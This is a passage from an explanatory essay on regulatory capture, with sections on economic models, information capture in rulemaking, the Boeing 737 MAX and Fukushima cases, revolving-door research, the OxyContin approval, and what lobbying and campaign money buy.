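Laffont and Tirole also find a reason to limit the agency's discretion, by which they mean how much the final decision depends on its report. Suppose the plant pollutes and the people living nearby are organized. When Congress is unsure of the firm's costs, it orders less output, so the neighbors would like the agency to hide evidence even when costs are high. Congress can reduce the neighbors' stake by making output depend less on the agency's report. This raises output in the uncertain case, which makes cost savings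 more valuable. Congress therefore raises the savings target, and the efficient firm's rent increases as the neighbors become better organized.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, consumers who want more output have no power, even if they organize, because they never gain when the agency withholds information. Becker thought that waste would weaken the groups that benefit from it, but Laffont and Tirole find that a group is more powerful when it wants inefficient regulation, because the agency can help a group only by withholding information.

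The model assumes that Congress wants only what is best for the public. Laffont and Tirole admit this is a simplification, and the history of the Minerals Management Service suggests it can be a serious one. Civil servants also don't usually get million-dollar bonuses for revealing what a utility wants hidden, although Congress can reward or punish an agency through its budget. The theory is also hard to test. If Congress follows the advice, the firm never pays a bribe, and outsiders see only an unremarkable contract and a slightly overpriced plant. The danger of capture may therefore have affected policy even where there are no bribes.

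There is another argument for weak incentives in safety regulation. According to the academy's account, a firm that keeps every dollar it saves will be tempted to save on quality, which matters most when buyers can't judge quality before they buy. Airline passengers, for example, can't judge the software on their plane.

### Too much information

Too much information can also leave an agency poorly informed. The law requires US federal agencies to consider every public comment on a draft rule, and nothing limits how long or technical the comments can be. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the law professor Wagner (2010) argues that this lets well-funded participants gain control of a rule by making it too expensive for anybody else to follow. They send letters, studies, follow-up memos and petitions for reconsideration. Agency staff struggle to keep up, and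 groups with small budgets eventually drop out.

Wagner calls this information capture. It can happen even when officials are neither corrupt nor sympathetic to the firms, and the firms don't intend to overwhelm anybody. The firms may only be protecting themselves in case they later want to challenge the rule in court. But Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam recommended it as a tactic in a 1978 book on how to play the regulatory game, quoted in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011). If an agency asks for a damaging document, they wrote, the best tactic is to "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material."

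Wagner and her colleagues studied the records of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules limiting toxic air pollution from particular industries, such as boat building and coke ovens. They chose this agency partly because it has a reputation for resisting the ordinary kinds of capture. Before publishing a proposal, the agency had on average 178 contacts with outside groups about each rule, and regulated firms dominated these contacts. More than half were informal, and the informal contacts alone outnumbered the later formal comments by more than two to one.

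The courts are partly responsible for this. If an agency changes a proposal too much after hearing from the public, judges may make it start again, so officials try to settle everything important before then. By the time the public can comment, the agency has often made its main decisions with help from the companies it will regulate. The records probably understate these contacts, because the agency didn't have to log them.

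Business also had the advantage in formal comments. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 to test whether comments changed what agencies finally did. Business commenters had an important influence on the content of the final rules, but other commenters didn't. Business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments. Wagner and colleagues, who put the sample at 40 rules from four agencies, add that the rules had a fairly low public profile. Business sent 57 percent of the comments. Nongovernmental organizations sent 22 percent, and only a small part of those came from public interest groups.

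An earlier study of eight rules by the political scientist Marissa Golden found less cause for concern. She concluded that agencies mostly resisted major changes, and that when they did make changes, they tended to side with commenters who had supported the proposal. The later study deserves more weight because eight rules is a small sample, but it looked at obscure rules, where Olson would expect business to do best, and that probably affected its results.

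Later research supports this. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules sent to the White House budget office for review. Rules were more likely to change there when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025) reports that researchers collected over 6,000 letters on 25 corporate governance rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission completed between 2007 and 2023. *Comments that Count* (2026), which also covers the commission's governance rules, finds that public companies mostly wrote to defend management, and that those that wrote often had weaker governance. It also finds that the commission was more likely to cite their letters in the final rules and to make significant changes in their favor.

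None of this proves that the rules got worse. Companies know more about their own factories than anyone else does, and some of their comments must have been right. An agency that corrects an unworkable deadline after a manufacturer complains has done its job. But agencies also respond to technical comments because those are the most likely to cause trouble in court, which has little to do with whether they serve the public. The law professor Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts what industry proposes, unless the agency could show otherwise. Carpenter and Moss would reject this test because it treats a correlation as proof. Still, the test would make the agency explain itself, which may be all outsiders can ask for when they can't follow the technical argument. AI companies now comment on proposed AI rules too,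 and few outsiders know as much about these companies' systems as the companies do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

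Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's engines, which were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, tended to lift the nose in certain maneuvers. The original version worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by as much as 2.5 degrees at a time. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle of its wings to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one.

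The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the design of Boeing's 737 MAX, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the agency's behalf. Congress has let the FAA delegate such work for decades, because the agency can't employ enough engineers to examine every part of every plane. Previously, the FAA mostly appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers and dealt with them directly. Under a system it adopted in 2005, a company can run its own certification unit and choose the people in it. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

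The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation. The committee's Democratic majority blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, the secrecy of Boeing's management and grossly inadequate oversight by the FAA. Much of the evidence concerned things that Boeing employees knew and the FAA didn't.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance let designers assume that pilots would react within about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, although several Boeing employees who represented the agency knew of it. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system because, according to the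 meeting notes, presenting it as a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to this.

In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. Boeing was expanding the software at about the same time, so this was no longer true. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed didn't learn of the change, and most pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the expansion either.

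Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX. Southwest had ordered 150 of the planes in 2011, so this promise alone put about $150 million at stake.

Boeing employed the people placed to report bad news to the FAA and decided their pay and promotions, so it didn't need an indirect way to do them favors. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, that makes 1 + λ close to 1, which means only a reward as large as the firm's whole stake will keep reports honest. The FAA offered no such reward. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in these roles said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A randomized trial of pollution auditors in India, published in 2013, had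 already provided evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an inspector.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA did receive some facts about MCAS, but in fragments that went to groups with little contact with one another. Nobody at the FAA could easily see how dangerous the whole system had become. This resembles Wagner's theory, except that here the important facts were scattered through the material or out of date.

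But a lack of information doesn't fully explain the FAA's decisions. After the first crash, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor on other safety questions, including how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected if an engine broke apart.

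Some parts of this story are better evidence of capture than others. An agency that has been deceived is not captured, because it may still want to protect the public. The managers who overruled their specialists are better evidence, because they had the facts and chose Boeing's position. The growth of delegation is harder to judge. Manufacturers lobbied for it, and weeks before the Lion Air crash Congress passed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate still more, but the practice had a respectable purpose and an excellent safety record. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer.

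The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, after most other countries had done so. That November, it took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes. These certificates confirm that each plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, and in 2022 it took back the same power for the 787 after Boeing found production defects. These measures gave the FAA more control over manufacturing, but Boeing had built the two planes that crashed with MCAS working as designed.

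In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the agency the power to approve the individuals in company certification units. It also barred the FAA from delegating certain findings about critical systems until the agency had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react.

Boeing has since recovered some of its powers, but this was delayed after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 and the FAA capped production of the model. In 2025 the agency renewed the authority of Boeing's certification unit for three years, until 2028. From September 29, 2025, it also let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 planes again, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff taking alternate weeks. FAA inspectors therefore still see a regular share of the planes themselves and can compare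 what they find with Boeing's reports.

### Fukushima

Unlike Boeing's regulator, which didn't know some of the most important facts, Japan's nuclear regulator knew about the danger and still failed to act. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament reported in July 2012 that the accident was "a profoundly manmade disaster" and named regulatory capture as a cause.

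The Japanese parliament's commission on the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident found that the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could knock out all power at the site. The regulators didn't force the company to prepare. TEPCO had more expertise than the officials supervising it, and the commission thought this let the company largely determine what the officials would require. The power companies' federation lobbied against stricter rules and prolonged the negotiations. The regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan replaced it in September 2012 with a new authority outside that ministry.

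This case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard than the Minerals Management Service case does, because the commission documented what the companies did and why. But the officials had their own reasons not to act. They had assured the public for years that the plants were safe, and new requirements would have suggested otherwise.

### Why regulators still need the industry

The law professor Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, thinks that keeping regulators away from the companies they oversee would often make regulation worse. Companies usually have information that nobody else has, and they are more willing to give it to a friendly regulator than to a hostile one. They can also warn officials about side effects that no outsider would foresee. She would rather stop calling every close relationship capture and find out when such relationships help.

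Reiss's main example is the FAA. Since 1975 it has let airlines and their staff report safety problems in return for a promise not to punish them in most cases. Between 1990 and 2009 it made such agreements with 73 carriers, and one researcher put the total number of reports at about 900,000. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, said the reports contained information that the FAA could not get in any other way, though critics could call the waiver a gift to the industry. The rate of fatal accidents on commercial airlines has fallen dramatically since the 1960s. Reiss acknowledges that many other things contributed and that she can't show how much the reports helped.

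She also describes how the FAA's friendliness with an airline went wrong. An FAA inspector warned about cracks in Southwest Airlines planes as early as 2003, but nothing happened because a senior FAA maintenance inspector was close to the airline's management. FAA staff let Southwest fly planes they knew had problems and even warned it about upcoming inspections.

The reporting program and Boeing's certification unit both relied on the industry's knowledge, but in different ways. Mechanics who reported mistakes gave the FAA information it would not otherwise have had, and the promise not to punish them removed a reason to stay silent. Boeing's unit did work that the FAA would otherwise have done itself, and its members had reasons not to speak up. The FAA could have learned a great deal from Boeing's engineers without having them do the work of its own engineers.

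A model in Tai's *Regulatory capture and quality* (2016) supports part of Reiss's case. In the model, an industry can influence a regulator by spending on lobbying that does the public no good, or by producing information that also improves the rules. If nobody can influence the regulator, the industry has no reason to produce that information. Tai concludes that the best regulator can be persuaded by good information but starts out more opposed to the industry than the public's representatives are. The industry then has to provide a lot of useful evidence to get what it wants, and the regulator's initial opposition offsets some of the industry's influence.

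A skeptical regulator still needs engineers of its own to pick out the useful evidence from a large volume of documents. Laffont and Tirole assume that the chance of discovering the truth depends on the agency's budget for investigation. If the budget is too small, even an honest agency will have little to report, and the firm won't need to pay anyone to keep quiet.

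## Staff who move between regulators and firms

A firm can't legally pay an official for a favorable decision, but it can usually hire the official a year or two later. Laffont and Tirole treated a future job as a less efficient bribe than cash. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may still prefer hiring because other officials can see whom it hires but not whom it bribes. If lenient officials keep getting good jobs, their colleagues can work out that the firm rewards leniency, without anyone making a deal that an investigator could find.

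The movement of staff between government and the firms it oversees is called "the revolving door". An examiner who leaves a banking agency to work for a bank she once supervised may have gone easy on it because she hoped for the job. She may have been unusually strict with banks to show employers how well she knew the rules. She may have treated this bank like any other and been hired because her old colleagues will answer her calls. Or she may have started her career in banking and kept a banker's outlook. Her résumé looks the same in all four cases, so researchers need to know what she did, when, and which firms it affected.

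| Effect | What officials should do | When or where it should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency in hope of a job | Favor the firms that might hire them | Shortly before they leave, and when those firms are hiring |
| Display of toughness | Enforce more strictly than colleagues who stay | Among those whose next employer most needs enforcement skills |
| Sale of contacts | Nothing unusual while in office | After they leave, for as long as their contacts stay in power |
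| Shared outlook | Favor people like their former colleagues, even with no job in prospect | Soon after they arrive from industry |

### Lobbyists who lose their senator

The sale of contacts is the easiest effect to isolate, because US lobbyists have to report their revenue and politicians sometimes leave office without warning. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist lost a connection but still knew just as much about legislation, and their revenue fell by an average of 24 percent. The fall was immediate and lasting, and larger when the senator had been more powerful. An early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), found that revenue also dropped sharply in a small group of cases where the senator's exit was unexpected,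 which makes it unlikely that the lobbyists were already winding down their business.

About three-quarters of the revenue survived, so clients were also paying for something else, such as knowledge or other contacts. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) tried to separate the value of contacts from that of expertise by tracking lobbyists when politicians changed committees. If a friendly senator moves to a defense committee, a lobbyist who sells health care expertise should keep working on health care, while one who sells access to that senator should take up defense. They found that lobbyists do tend to follow their politicians to new subjects. They also found a group of experts whom even politicians of the opposite party listen to, but the pay premium was more consistent for contacts than for expertise.

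Companies seem to value people who leave the executive branch. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) found that firms were more likely to win government contracts after they appointed a recent regulator. Emery and Faccio lean toward the explanation that former regulators know how government buys things, although some of the contracts later became more expensive through renegotiation. AI companies may value former officials too, and have hired over 100 former senior Biden administration staff, according to the Revolving Door Project (2026).

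### Patent examiners and their next employers

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention gets a patent and how much the patent covers. After two years they typically earn between $75,000 and $104,000. Many then join the law firms that file applications for inventors, where someone with a law degree can start on as much as $160,000. The cover sheets of the office's letters name both the examiner and the law firm, so examiners know that the firm's lawyers will remember who turned them down.

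Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit, so examiners can't pick easy ones from a firm they like. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's decisions on her future employer's applications with her decisions on other firms' applications, and allowed for the possibility that some firms file better ones. Examiners granted 63 percent of all applications. The grant rate for a future employer was 8.5 percentage points higher than otherwise expected, and the difference was up to 11.9 points in less strict comparisons.

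Examiners who left were also more lenient toward other firms in the same ZIP code as their next employer, presumably places they might have worked. They favored their future employers by an average of 7.4 points in years when private employment grew weakly and 16 points in years when it grew strongly. They also granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, where they tended to find jobs, while examiners who stayed at the agency showed no such pattern. Hope of a job can explain all of this more easily than another possibility, that examiners admired a firm's work, approved more of it for that reason, and later applied for a job there.

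The leniency also lowered the quality of the patents the office approved. Patents granted to examiners' future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents. The patents these examiners granted to everyone else were cited somewhat more often than those their colleagues granted, which suggests that they were good examiners who made exceptions for future employers.

These results may not apply to agencies that work more openly. A junior patent examiner decides alone, and a busy supervisor usually approves the decision. Engstrom argues in *Corralling Capture* that capture is a greater danger in individual decisions like these than in rulemaking, where an agency has to publish its proposals and hear objections.

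The patent data also can't show that someone wanted a private job until they have taken one. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses salaries to detect that wish while people are still in government. For a year after leaving, senior federal officials may not contact their old agency to influence its decisions. The law counts officials as senior once their base pay reaches a set threshold, so those who want to stay attractive to private employers have a reason to stay just below it. In the payroll records of 22 million federal employees, 35 agencies had an unusual cluster of salaries just under the threshold. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its cluster appeared only after the exemption ended.

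In the 2023 draft, 31 percent of staff at the agencies with clusters held their pay down, giving up about $11,000 each. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) cites a later version in which 49 percent did so and gave up 7.4 percent of their potential pay. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to see why so many people would turn down raises if they didn't care about outside jobs. It is less clear whether this made them lenient. The agencies with clusters issued fewer rules, and their rules cost less to comply with, but Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledge that these agencies differ from others in ways that might explain this. Lower compliance costs also don't necessarily mean that a rule is bad.

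Older evidence on timing also suggests leniency. In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) reports that members of the Federal Communications Commission who later worked for industry increased their support for it by nearly 11 percent in their last year in office. He also warns that in early studies of the commission, it is hard to separate the effects of the revolving door and commissioners' party loyalties.

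### Prosecutors who get tougher

On average, SEC lawyers who left to defend companies against the agency had not been soft on companies beforehand, so leniency alone does not explain these moves. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014; published in a journal in 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil suits over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of them later joined private law firms.

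deHaan and colleagues measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, by whether criminal proceedings accompanied the suit, and by whether the lawyers charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who later joined any private firm won higher damages in cases that involved them, but on the other measures they were no different from their colleagues. A clearer pattern emerged among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. For each additional case that the future employer had defended in the sample, damages were 28 percent higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8 percent more likely, and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4 percent more likely.

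This is what we would expect if SEC lawyers act tough to impress future employers. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how the agency builds a strong case. It also has less reason than its clients to resent a large penalty, because the clients pay it, and a tough prosecutor may even bring the firm business. deHaan and colleagues didn't find the same toughness among able lawyers who went elsewhere, which we would expect if ability explained both the toughness and the good offers. The results also held when they accounted for how likely each lawyer was to leave.

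The data, however, cover only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could help its clients much more by persuading the agency not to sue, which no court docket would record. There were also some signs that, on certain measures, SEC lawyers who later joined the specialist firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington, close to the agency's leaders, or joined a firm with many former SEC lawyers, where contacts are likely to be most useful.

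Other research on financial regulators gives reason to doubt that they usually get private jobs by being lenient. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite studies in which lenient bank regulators struggled to find such jobs. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, found that senior regulators who moved between government and industry enforced the rules more strictly.

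These findings are compatible with the patent study because an official can be strict in general and still favor one firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how examiners treated the particular firms that hired them, while deHaan and colleagues mostly measured how tough lawyers were across all their cases. deHaan and colleagues also mention research on credit rating analysts who went to work for companies they had rated, which found that these analysts tended to be tough raters until their last year. An agency could have excellent enforcement statistics while some of its best people favored the firms they hoped to join.

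### Officials who see things the industry's way

Some officials may favor an industry without wanting anything from it. Kwak calls this cultural capture and describes three ways it can happen. The first is through identity. People more readily accept arguments from those they regard as members of their own group, so a regulator who thinks of herself as a financial expert may trust bankers more than consumer advocates. The second is through status, since officials may defer to people who seem richer, cleverer or more successful. The third is through relationships, because it is unpleasant to rule against somebody you know and will see again. All three may influence a former banker at a banking agency, and they may also influence an official who only went to the same university as the bankers.

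The theory is very hard to test. In the years before the financial crisis, regulators came to believe that what was good for Wall Street was good for the country. Kwak thinks culture helps explain why, but the regulators may simply have found the banks' arguments convincing. Engstrom complains that this kind of capture begins to look like the ordinary competition of ideas. To show that culture made the difference, a researcher would need to know what the same officials would have decided if strangers had made the same arguments.

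The SEC's accountants review the financial statements of public companies, and most of these accountants used to work for one of the four big firms that audit those companies. A reviewer may have to check accounts that her former colleagues have already approved. For *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) collected the work histories of more than 250 reviewers and the results of over 19,000 reviews. They then looked at statements that companies later had to correct, so they knew there was an error to find.

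Teams with a reviewer who had worked for the company's auditor caught the error 16 to 19 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for other teams, according to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. The 2024 account of the research gave a smaller difference, about 30 percent. Reviewers with this connection asked fewer questions about the areas that turned out to be wrong, and when they did ask, they were less likely to get the company to make corrections.

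The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the agency and then faded. It was also weaker for people who had worked somewhere else between the audit firm and the SEC. If the effect came from hope of a job, it should have grown as reviewers neared departure, so the timing fits a shared outlook better. Toynbee suspects that the reviewers don't realize they are doing it. Still, this may not be the kind of sympathy Kwak has in mind. A reviewer who learned accounting at the same firm as the auditors may overlook the same mistakes they did, even if she has no warm feelings toward them.

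deHaan and colleagues found no such effect among SEC lawyers. Those who had come from private law firms got about the same results as the rest. But this part of their data was small, and it compared lawyers with and without private experience, whereas Kubic and colleagues looked for a tie to the particular firm whose work was under review. A background in the industry may matter less than a connection to the people whose work an official has to judge.

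### The approval of OxyContin

In December 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved OxyContin, a painkiller made by Purdue Pharma that released the opioid oxycodone over about twelve hours. The label stated that this delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug. Purdue had run no clinical studies to test this, the journalist Patrick Radden Keefe reported in The New Yorker in 2017. People soon discovered that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once. Annual sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000, according to the physician Art Van Zee. In 2001 the FDA removed the claim from the label and added its strongest kind of warning.

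Curtis Wright, the medical officer who oversaw the FDA's review, left the agency in 1997. After a short time at another drug company, he joined Purdue in 1998. Keefe's book *Empire of Pain* (2021) puts Wright's first-year pay package at nearly $400,000. Keefe also describes a confidential 2006 memo by federal prosecutors. According to the memo, Purdue employees had rented a room near the FDA's offices and spent several days there helping Wright review their own application.

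No investigation has published evidence that Purdue offered Wright a job while he was reviewing the drug, though many people think he obviously traded the label for one. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin and admitted that employees had marketed it as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. Prosecutors charged nobody at the FDA in that case. When congressional auditors asked about the label in 2003, FDA officials said they had believed slow release would make the drug less attractive to abusers and hadn't foreseen that so many people would crush it.

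In his own review, Wright found that the drug had no significant advantage over existing treatment except that patients could take it less often, and he advised taking care to limit promotion against competing products. These statements count against the simplest explanation, that he favored Purdue to earn a job there, because someone with that aim had good reason to leave them out. But the untested sentence on the label helped Purdue's sales force far more than a caution could hurt it in a document that few doctors would read.

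A reviewer might have approved that sentence because he hoped for a job, had come to trust the people he worked with, or knew too little about how drug users behave. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare an examiner's treatment of her future employer with hundreds of her other decisions, but a single approval allows no such comparison. The company's help with the review is better evidence of capture than the reviewer's later job, because it shows the company influencing the agency's work at the time. It doesn't show that the sentence would have been different without that help. Opioid companies had other ways to weaken oversight, including the 2016 law that limited drug enforcement.

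### Closing the door

A one-year ban on joining the industry would not have kept Wright from Purdue, since he took the job more than a year after leaving the FDA. The SEC's waiting period also looks too short. New reviewers have a 3 percent chance of being assigned to a company that their old firm audits, but the chance rises to 25 percent in their second year. The effect on their work lasts for several years.

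Longer bans could keep good people out of government. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) found that after states restricted what legislators could do after leaving office, fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures and more elections went uncontested. The drop in candidates was particularly large among independents and moderates. Accountants may react differently from politicians, but an agency that pays much less than industry needs other ways to attract recruits, and the prospect of a better job later is one of them. Tabakovic and Wollmann decline to recommend a ban for this reason, and because the hope of a private job may make examiners work harder.

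Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their payroll results to estimate the effects of abolishing the existing one-year restriction. In their model, recruitment rises by 0.1 percent and leniency by 1.3 percent. This suggests that the restriction deters very few recruits but also does little to reduce leniency. A stricter version with the same salary threshold would give more officials a reason to keep their pay below it.

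De Chiara and Schwarz think it is usually better to make the right to leave depend on what the official decided. For instance, an official who ruled against a firm might be free to join it, while one who ruled in its favor would have to wait. That could work for a single large decision like a drug approval, but it would be hard to apply to a patent examiner who has made hundreds of decisions for and against the same firm. The SEC could more simply assign its reviewers to companies that their old employers don't audit. Nobody would have to give up a future job, although Toynbee notes that a small staff makes even a longer waiting period difficult to arrange.

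## What lobbying and campaign money buy

A firm can hire officials only after they leave government, but it can spend money on elections and lobbying at any time. American companies may not give their own money to candidates for Congress, but they can set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations, mostly from managers, and can give each candidate up to $10,000 over a two-year election cycle. The law does not limit how much companies spend on lobbyists.

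Stigler thought that industries paid for regulation partly with campaign contributions. But in 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why, if policy was for sale so cheaply, companies bought so little of it.

### The puzzle of low spending

*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that political contributions were still small compared with the government spending and subsidies at stake. Candidates and parties raised almost $3 billion for the 2000 elections, when the federal government spent $2 trillion a year. Defense contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million, while the government bought about $134 billion in goods and services from the industry. The sugar industry seemed to get an even larger return on its contributions. By one estimate, the House would have voted to end the sugar subsidy in 1985 if the industry had contributed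 nothing. The industry gave $192,000, and the subsidy was worth more than $5 billion over five years.

Four in ten Fortune 500 companies had no PAC, the average PAC contribution was $1,700, and only 4 percent of contributions came close to the legal limit. If contributions brought such high returns, more companies should have given, and in larger amounts.

Campaign contributions may not buy votes. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 studies of how PAC money affected voting in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, the money had no statistically significant effect or seemed to lose votes. Even the tests in which money seemed to win votes are hard to interpret, because industries give to legislators who already agree with them. The researchers therefore ran their own test, using the US Chamber of Commerce's ratings of how often House members voted its way between 1978 and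 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points in a member's rating, on a scale of 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican added more than 30. When they compared each member only with that member's own record in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

Ansolabehere and colleagues think most campaign giving is more like donating to charity than investing. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each in the 2000 elections, and few of them can have expected a favor in return. Politicians can raise money from these people, so they don't need to sell policy to an industry.

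That explanation is less reassuring now than in 2003. Since 2010, super PACs have been able to raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates, so a few donors can supply much more of the money in a race. The voting studies also leave out most of what companies do to influence policy. Interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions in 1997 and 1998, and much lobbying happens long before a vote.

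### From money to policy

Money can at least buy access. Legislators can't meet everyone who wants to see them, and a contribution improves the odds of getting an appointment. One estimate from the 1980s put the price of an hour of a legislator's time at around $10,000. Donors still have to persuade the legislator, but people without an appointment don't get to try.

An industry can also help legislators who already agree with it. A member with a small staff may not have time to write a technical bill, find supporters and answer objections, and lobbyists will do much of this work for free. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff called this help a legislative subsidy in 2006. Suppose a representative wants to help both her local refineries and schools. If the refiners' lobbyists bring her a finished bill and nobody brings her one on schools, she may spend the year on refineries. The lobbyists have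 changed what she works on without changing her opinions, so their influence would not show in her voting record.

Lobbyists may have more influence over what Congress considers than over how it votes. A committee chair can block a proposal by never scheduling it, and no other member has to take a public position. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, followed 538 energy policies through the Congress of 2007 and 2008. About 72 percent never reached the floor of the House or Senate. Policies also moved between bills. For example, after an energy bill that would have extended a tax credit for solar power failed, Congress put the extension into the law that bailed out the banks.

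Finally, an industry can threaten to spend money against a legislator. Suppose an industry has $5 million, enough to reduce one representative's chance of reelection by ten percentage points. She would accept a four-point reduction to support a proposed safety rule, but not a ten-point one. If she believes the threat, she drops the rule. Campaign records then show no spending, and the industry can use the same $5 million to threaten somebody else.

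The same $5 million can deter a large group. Suppose fifty representatives feel as she does, and the industry can afford to attack only one of them. If three defy it and are equally likely to be attacked, each faces an expected loss of about 3.3 points, which they would all accept. But a representative who thinks the other 49 will give in expects to lose ten points if she defies the industry, so she gives in too. The industry can therefore stop all fifty as long as they don't trust one another to defy it.

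A threat to spend against a legislator works only if she believes it, however. Once she has voted against the industry, punishing her costs money and doesn't change her vote. An industry may therefore need to punish a legislator occasionally so that others take its threats seriously, and cryptocurrency and AI companies now have super PACs large enough to do this. Smaller sums are less threatening, since an extra $100,000 probably moved the vote share in a typical House race by no more than one percentage point, according to Ansolabehere and colleagues.

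Such threats leave little evidence when they succeed, so it is hard to tell how often they work. Kang suggests that the mere presence of well-equipped interest groups in Washington may keep some policies off the agenda, but didn't test this. Without testimony or internal documents, a researcher can't tell a legislator who feared an industry from one who never cared about the rule.

### The $220 return

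The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a tax break. American companies used to owe US tax on most foreign profits only when they brought the money home. In 2004 Congress temporarily cut the tax rate on profits brought home from 35 percent to 5.25 percent. The Christian Science Monitor (2009) reported that some 840 companies brought back more than $312 billion.

*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) calculated that companies lobbying for a tax holiday saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent, a return of 22,000 percent. According to a news report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%*, 93 companies spent $283 million and saved more than $62 billion.

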